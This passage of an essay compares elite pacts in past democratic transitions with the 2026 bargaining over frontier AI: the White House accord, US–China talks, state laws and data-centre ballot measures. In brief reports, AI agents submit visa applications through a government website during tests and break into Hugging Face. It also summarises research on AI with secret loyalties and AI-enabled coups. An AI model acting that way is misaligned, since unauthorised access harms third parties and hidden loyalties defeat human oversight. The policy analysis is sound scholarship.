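The authors doubt that any single factor explains the pattern. They suggest, without testing the idea, that much depended on whether members of the ruling elite thought reform better than the alternatives, and that international conditions influenced this. In the Philippines, American pressure pushed Ferdinand Marcos into an early election, and his allies deserted him in 1986 once it was clear that Washington would not protect him. Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms had a similar effect on the communist parties of Eastern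 Europe, and foreign lenders pressed African governments such as Kenya's to allow competitive elections. After the attacks of September 2001, Western governments worried more about the stability of friendly dictatorships, and China offered loans and diplomatic support without political conditions. When the Egyptian army seized power in 2013, American officials avoided calling it a coup and withheld only part of their military aid, which they restored in 2015. In Przeworski's liberalization game, a dependable foreign patron makes soft-liners value a closed regime more and may also make repression more likely to work, so a crowd of the same size is less likely to persuade them to concede.

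## Who is setting the terms for advanced AI

The transitions in these studies all concern who governs a country. In 2026 a few companies and governments bargained over early rules for frontier models, the most capable AI systems. Those rules could become the founding terms of an AI transition, the period in which AI systems come to do much of the work, research and administration that people do now.

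### Laws in Europe and the American states

Legislatures acted before the bargaining of 2026. In 2024 the European Parliament and the EU's member governments passed the AI Act, which applies to any company that offers AI models in the EU. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce the risks those models pose and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. The companies had no vote, but they and more than a thousand other participants commented on a code of practice that explains how to comply. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, but the Act still binds it.

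California passed its own law in September 2025. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state, which can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York followed in December with a similar law that takes effect in January 2027, so legislators in two states have written rules for products used worldwide.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, responded on 2 June 2026 with a proposal to write such state laws into federal law. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that the proposal came a day after a presidential order on AI and in the same week that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. In *a blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI argued that democratic processes should settle such choices and offered developers' existing voluntary commitments as building blocks.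 Two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, were circulating their own draft bill at the time.

### Amodei's proposal to slow down

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each laboratory, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the first. According to the news agency ANI, Altman promised that OpenAI would match that commitment, and Elon Musk, who controls the developer xAI, posted "Dario is right". President Donald Trump dismissed the idea that AI could take over the world and said the United States could not let China take the lead, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), published by the Russian state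 outlet Sputnik.

A company can admit evaluators without losing much to its rivals. Slowing down is harder, because a company that slows alone may lose customers, and one that carries on while its rivals slow may gain them. Soft-liners and moderates faced a similar temptation in Przeworski's second game. Evaluators inside the laboratories could reduce the temptation if they were free to tell rivals when a company broke an agreement to slow down. American antitrust law may also prohibit competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, so the companies would probably need the government's permission.

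### The White House accord

Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the one-page accord. Each company agreed to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical threats. It also agreed to set up an internal team to check those controls, work with an independent outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee both. The signatories added that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

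The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and described the approach as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories named no common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor.

The arrangement had a precedent in July 2023, when seven companies promised President Joe Biden that independent experts would carry out part of their security testing. Fortune (2023) reported that the White House meant those promises as an immediate step while it pressed Congress for a law. Amazon and Microsoft signed in 2023 but not in 2026.

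The Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, attended the September meeting, but nobody signed on behalf of Congress, the states, the companies' employees or any foreign government. On 4 October, after the companies had signed, Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It would reach out to consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

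Clayton's group must report within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. Its charter raises the question of whether the law should require laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Clayton cited a recent incident as a reason for mandatory reporting: Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of AI systems that hack websites.

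On 3 December officials met the signatories and announced the first dates. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor, form their internal teams and publish a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and their board committees "will aim" to meet by the same day, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Missing these dates would not in itself break the law, but the Federal Trade Commission could in principle treat a broken public promise as deception. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice-chair of the task force.

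Congress had still not regulated frontier models by late November. Trahan complained in October that the task force lacked congressional authorization. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, another Democrat, Yassamin Ansari, demanded a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, and said this could not wait until 2027. The Republicans lost ground in the November midterm elections, and the new Congress will meet in January, a few weeks before Clayton's report is due.

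### Washington and Beijing

The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led a first round of AI talks in September. Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed at the White House to continue them and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. The next meeting was due by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026)). Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides also expected to compare methods of testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

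Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. VOA reported that Bessent said afterwards they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but that no written statement included this. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) observed that, ten days before the next formal round was due, neither government had explained who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, gave the date of that round as 27 November in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear whether that round took place.

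Neither the US nor China has agreed to compete less. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Back in Washington, Trump said that the two countries could create safeguards together, but also that "Whoever wins SI [superintelligence] wins" (Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026)). No third government takes part in the US–China dialogue. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended the Trump–Xi summits in May and September, which gave the company closer access than most governments had.

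### Which of these are pacts

The table compares each arrangement with the features of a pact, and adds whether anyone could punish a breach.

| | Few members | Mutual guarantees | Less competition | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six companies and the president | Implied at most | No | No legal penalty |
| US–China dialogue | Two governments | A promise to warn each other | No | None announced |
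| Amodei's proposal | The leading laboratories | Each would rely on the others to slow down | Yes, if they adopted it | Evaluators might detect breaches |
| EU and state laws | No, legislatures passed them | No | No, but everyone covered has minimum duties | Fines |

Only Amodei's proposal would create a pact, and the companies have adopted only the part that does not restrain competition. If they adopted the rest, they would face Przeworski's objection that a pact can become a cartel. The US–China dialogue so far consists of a declaration and a communication channel, and the European and state laws are ordinary legislation.

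The accord is harder to classify. It resembles a pact in that both sides gained something. The companies promised controls, and the president left them free to keep building without new federal rules. But Trump cannot bind Congress, the states or his successor, and the signatories themselves mentioned future laws, so as written it is a declaration. Unwritten terms can still matter later. Uruguay's Naval Club agreement never mentioned trials, yet legislators invoked it two years later to justify immunity for the army. Companies could similarly argue that the government had promised to let them regulate themselves, although the sentence about codification would weaken that argument.

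### How far the comparison holds

AI agreements most obviously resemble elite pacts in how few people make them. Six companies and two governments made most of the agreements of 2026, and the task force was to consult the public only after the accord was signed. The negotiators also know little about their future positions, much like party leaders before a founding election. Cautious party leaders chose proportional representation as insurance against losing, and laboratories could accept common limits for the same reason. But Poland's communists chose majority rule because they expected to win, and a president who believes his country leads in AI likewise has little reason to accept such limits.

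Early terms may also last because they give some people a reason to defend them. Companies that write the first safety standards can fit them to their own practices, which later entrants would then have to copy. Auditors would want to keep the clients those standards bring them. Reliance on voluntary promises has continued since 2023 through a change of president and party.

The politics of advanced AI differ from these transitions at least as much as they resemble them. No dictatorship is leaving office, so nobody has to offer guarantees to officers who might otherwise stage a coup. In the American debate, China is sometimes treated as a similar threat, the danger that will follow if anyone asks too much of the companies. But a foreign competitor cannot overthrow the government for passing a safety law, and Congress can investigate whether such a law would cause the United States to lose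 its lead.

Negotiators in Spain and Poland also had to agree on founding terms because the old rule-making procedures had lost their authority. The United States and the EU still have legislatures that can pass laws and courts that can enforce them. According to Hindustan Times, Clayton expects AI governance to develop through dialogue and has pointed to how the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve manage risk.

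Companies are not regimes either. They have no armies and collect no taxes, and their leaders can resign without causing a constitutional crisis, as Huang did in November. Their power could resemble a regime's more closely if governments began to depend on their systems for administration and defence, but that would be a later stage of the AI transition than the one in which the companies signed the accord.

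The technology could also make any terms obsolete. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and California's law applies from 10^26. If developers learn to achieve the same abilities with less computation, their models would fall below both thresholds. Chile's electoral system never faced this problem, because what counted as a vote did not change between 1989 and 2013.

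### Lock-in or ordinary revision

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse argue that AI systems able to do research could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, while human institutions would still deliberate at their usual speed. At that rate, the sixteen years for which Chile's appointed senators outlasted the dictatorship would bring 160 years' worth of technological progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse list several dangers, including extreme concentrations of power and "lock-in", in which a group makes its values or institutions permanent. They also argue that people cannot leave all these problems for more capable AI systems to solve later, because some opportunities to act will close first.

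Their argument suggests that advanced AI could make authoritarian enclaves last longer. In the past, these enclaves have disappeared mainly because their defenders lost interest in them or the power to protect them. Chile's right gave up the appointed senators when they stopped serving its interests, and Argentina's officers lost their immunity once nobody feared a revolt. When Pinochet asked for emergency powers on the night he lost the plebiscite, the other commanders refused. If machines did the work of soldiers and officials, a ruler would need fewer people's consent, and the machines could keep enforcing a rule after its human supporters had retired or changed their minds.

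The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a slower process. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI with electricity and argue that its effects depend on how fast organizations and laws adapt, which usually takes decades. On this view, legislators will have time to notice and correct mistakes. American policy in 2026 gives this view some support. In June Trump ordered a voluntary system for government scrutiny of models before release, in September he turned to self-policing, and by October Clayton was considering mandatory reports.

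These changes show that a president can easily revise terms that bind nobody. They are weaker evidence about terms that give someone a lasting advantage, and the accord does little to change who owns the strongest systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse's fear depends on whether, before legislatures set limits, a few people gain control of systems that can enforce their decisions, not on whether the accord lasts. The two sides disagree mainly about how much time is left to set those limits.

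## Whether publics could force their way into an AI settlement

The public had no part in the White House accord. Publics influenced earlier settlements when rulers needed something from them or feared what they might do next. Advanced AI could make governments and companies less dependent on people.

### What gave publics leverage

| Source of leverage | Example | What wide automation could change |
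|---|---|---|
| Stopping work | Millions of South Africans struck for two days in August 1992, weeks before the agreement on an elected assembly | A strike costs an employer little if machines can do the work |
| Soldiers refusing orders | Chile's other commanders denied Pinochet emergency powers in 1988 | Armed machines would obey whoever controlled them |
| Votes | Poles elected Solidarity's candidates to all but one of the seats it contested in 1989 | People could still vote, but a loser would need fewer helpers to ignore the result |
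| Splits among rulers | The Polish communists' allied parties changed sides in August 1989 | Rulers would depend on fewer officials and allies who could desert them |
| Outside sponsors | Marcos's allies left him in 1986 once Washington would not protect him | Foreign governments could still restrict trade, but they might fear falling behind in AI |

Strikes look like the form of public pressure most vulnerable to automation. People could still stop work briefly to show whose side they were on, as Czechoslovaks did in 1989, but this would frighten a government only if they could take further action afterwards.

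Soldiers' refusal to obey has not always helped democracy. In Argentina in 1987 it shielded officers from trial, and President Alfonsín would have been better off with obedient machines. If machines replace soldiers, part of the power to refuse passes to the people who build them. Anthropic used that power early in 2026 when it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk". TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their employers to resist the same pressure. At the time, both companies were reportedly negotiating for the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. So one company's refusal may only move the work to a competitor.

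Outside sponsors would matter less in the United States than they did in the Philippines, because no foreign government has comparable influence over the U.S. government. The European Union has some influence over American companies because it can fine them.

### The argument that leverage will fade

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing power. Their argument has six premises:

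1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems in line deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also do so without trying, because the systems cannot run without their labour and thought.
3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue those outcomes more effectively.
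5. Losses in one area spread to others, as when companies use their wealth to shape policy and gain more wealth.
6. If enough of these systems drift, people end up unable to command resources or influence events, perhaps permanently.

The paper describes three ways states depend on their people, all of which AI could end. Governments need taxes from people's work, so they invest in schools and health. They need police and soldiers, who come from the population and can disobey. They also need officials to apply the law, and those officials have some discretion. A government that collected its taxes from AI companies and used machines to watch and disperse protesters would lose little by ignoring its citizens, even if it kept holding elections.

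The dispute is mostly about whether governments that need people less will also serve them less. Kulveit and colleagues' main evidence that they will is the rentier state, which is funded by oil revenue rather than by taxes on its citizens. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a related argument by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, who call the danger an "intelligence curse". *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI use, recommends passing such a tax before governments lose their reason to care about citizens. The paper overstates the parallel with oil states by claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both governments spend heavily on their citizens but allow them little political say.

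Researchers disagree about how much oil harms democracy. Michael Ross, in *The Oil Curse* (2012), found that oil-producing states had become markedly more likely than others to be autocracies since about 1980. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed countries over much longer periods and found no such effect. Venezuela fits both accounts, because oil paid for its democratic pact for decades and later helped Chávez govern without his opponents' consent. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. If AI revenue affects politics as oil revenue does, a country's institutions when the revenue arrives may matter more than the revenue itself.

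*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a faster danger. Anyone who has tried to seize power has needed many people to cooperate. In Brazil, for example, the commanders of the army and the air force refused to join the 2022 plot. The paper identifies three ways AI could remove this obstacle. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that others then use. A small group could keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to plan a coup or carry out cyberattacks.

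They recommend that developers train AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, that independent experts check systems for hidden loyalties, and that no single person control the most capable ones. A well-designed military system might refuse an illegal order more reliably than a frightened conscript. Whether AI makes coups easier therefore depends heavily on who sets those rules and who can check that systems follow them, and citizens still have some influence over both.

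### Replies to the argument

Automation may be only partial. Some forecasters expect AI to create new jobs as it removes old ones, as earlier machines did. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of American output has stayed around 60 per cent for over a century, so the change they fear was not yet visible in that figure. But a union can lose its leverage long before machines do all the work, if they can do enough of it for the employer to outlast a strike.

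*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Wars, shortages of chips and electricity, or hostile voters could interrupt it.

Another reply is that people could still vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes giving AI agents a legal form similar to a company, argues that governments could tax the agents' earnings and that the remedies for other kinds of disempowerment are political. This holds only while somebody enforces election results, as Chile's other commanders in effect did in 1988. The value of a vote therefore depends on officers and officials whose own jobs might be automated.

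Companies also still need planning permission, electricity, customers and staff. People have been testing this kind of leverage since 2025.

### Statements, protests and employees' letters

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published its Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. In a survey the institute published with the statement, 64 per cent of American adults wanted no superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or none ever. More than 100,000 people have signed the statement, including leading computer scientists and the conservative activist Steve Bannon, but no government has adopted the ban.

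Street protests against the AI laboratories have been tiny by comparison. About 60 people demonstrated at Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025, far too few to count as a campaign in Dahl and colleagues' study of protest. A few activists went on hunger strike outside laboratories that September.

The companies' employees are few but harder to replace. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 staff threatened to leave in November 2023 after its board dismissed Sam Altman, and he returned within five days. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and Google did not renew the contract.

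On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, employees of the leading laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted by SmarterX). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, stresses that they wanted to be able to slow down if necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

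The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the statement. In its endorsement, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI accepted that the world might one day need to pace AI development. The letter was therefore closer to a split within the elite than to pressure from below. Altman had been moving the same way, saying that developers might have to slow down to give society time to adapt (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The employees made a request without threatening to stop work. They would also lose leverage if AI systems took over AI research, the development they wanted to be able to slow.

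### Data centres and the November elections

Publics have had most success against data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI systems run on. On 3 November 2026 voters in ten states decided 41 local measures, and the side that favoured limits won 40. Voters approved 27 measures to limit data centres, including five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, and defeated 13 that favoured them (Bonatesta, *Voters favored limiting data center development*, 2026). More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, and a campaign group estimated that the industry and its allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1 (Mother Jones, *Midterm rout for data centers*, 2026).

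These votes had limited effects. Just over half of the results came from Ohio, and nine of the 41 measures were non-binding. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) points out that many of the measures apply only to large sites or for 180 days, and that state law often protects already approved projects. Owners of existing data centres may even gain, since they will face less new competition. Companies can also build elsewhere, and Google has announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia.

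Opposing data centres is also different from opposing the companies' power over AI. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) describes an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults in which 65 per cent of respondents and 52 per cent of Republicans opposed a data centre in their community. Asked why, 28 per cent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent utility costs. Only 13 per cent expressed distrust of AI or its industry.

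The Democrats won both chambers of Congress on the same day. *The AI Election* (2026), a count by the campaign group Tech Oversight, found advertisements about holding technology companies to account in 136 races for Congress or governor. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who had taken a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. The Texas governor, Greg Abbott, had promised to make his state the centre of AI development, then announced a halt to new permits before the election and still lost. His reversal is a clear example of a politician giving way because he feared voters, although Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that the state went on issuing some permits.

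Industry money bought less than its donors had hoped. The two largest networks of AI super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections, put $50.7 million into the primaries but only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to an Intercept analysis summarized in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). The networks also opposed each other. One, partly funded by OpenAI's president, favours the industry, while the other, tied to Anthropic, supports stricter rules (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, 2026). Industry money helped defeat Alex Bores, a New York legislator, in his congressional primary, but in South Carolina a related group spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham, who lost.

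It is unclear how much AI contributed to the result. In an NBC exit poll, 23 per cent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote and another 33 per cent called them a major factor. But Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) cites an October poll in which fewer than 1 per cent named AI and data centres as their most important issue. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area and still voted Republican. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated 13 of the 15 defeated House Republicans as AI boosters, but that figure means little without the share of boosters among those who kept their seats. The new majority can hold hearings and subpoena executives, but it needs Trump's signature or two-thirds of both chambers to pass a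 law.

### Experiments in public deliberation

Elections let people reject a candidate or a building project but seldom let them write rules. Some developers and governments have tried to involve citizens directly. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI model. Participants cast more than 38,000 votes, and the principles they favoured overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own. A test model that Anthropic trained on the participants' principles showed less social bias than its standard model and was about as capable. Anthropic did not release the test model, but it later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disabled people, to the rules for its products.

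Other developers that consulted the public kept the same control over the outcome. Meta and Stanford University brought together some 1,500 people in four countries in 2023 to discuss how AI chatbots should behave. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people how its models should respond in difficult cases and changed parts of its published rules where it agreed with them.

Governments have gone a little further. Belgium convened 60 randomly chosen citizens in 2024 to advise on European AI policy. In Taiwan that March, about 450 randomly chosen citizens discussed online how to stop fraudulent advertisements that used AI to imitate famous people. Taiwan's parliament passed a law in July that made large platforms responsible for verifying their advertisers. The law is the closest any of these exercises came to a binding result, but parliament could have ignored the citizens. None of the developers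 promised in advance to accept the participants' decisions.

### What the older transitions suggest

If citizens want a part in an AI settlement, they will probably need organizations that exist before the bargaining starts, as Poles and Czechoslovaks had in 1989 and Romanians did not. Kadivar's results on long campaigns and the record of talks that included unions support this. But countries with strong unions may differ in other ways, and Dahl and colleagues estimate that the effect of protest had faded by about 2014. The data-centre campaigners have learned how to win local votes, but it is unknown whether people who organized over electricity bills would also campaign about auditors or the pace of research. Unions would have to bargain over AI while their members are still hard to replace.

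A vote scheduled for after the bargain gives the public a chance to undo it. Poland's election undid the bargain there within weeks, Hungary's referendum of November 1989 removed the ruling party's main guarantee, and Chileans rejected two constitutions, each written by one side. The evidence comes from case histories, because none of the statistical studies isolates the effect of a later vote. Such votes also have limits. Uruguayans upheld their army's immunity in 1989 while they still feared the army, and Spaniards in 1976 could not vote for free elections without accepting the king. Nobody scheduled a vote on the White House accord, and the midterms only happened to fall five weeks later. Voters in Grove City, Ohio, have now reserved the right to approve any development that uses more than 20 megawatts of electricity, and legislators could require similar votes on larger decisions.

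The evidence for clauses that expire is thinner. South Africa's guaranteed cabinet seats lasted no more than five years, whereas Chile's four-sevenths rule, which had no end date, lasted 33. But rulers may accept an end date because they are too weak to demand more, so the date itself may not explain the difference. An expiring clause in an AI settlement would force the company or official who benefits to win a new vote under changed conditions to keep it. Protections for the public can expire too, as Maine's moratoriums will after 180 days, and then residents have to organize again.
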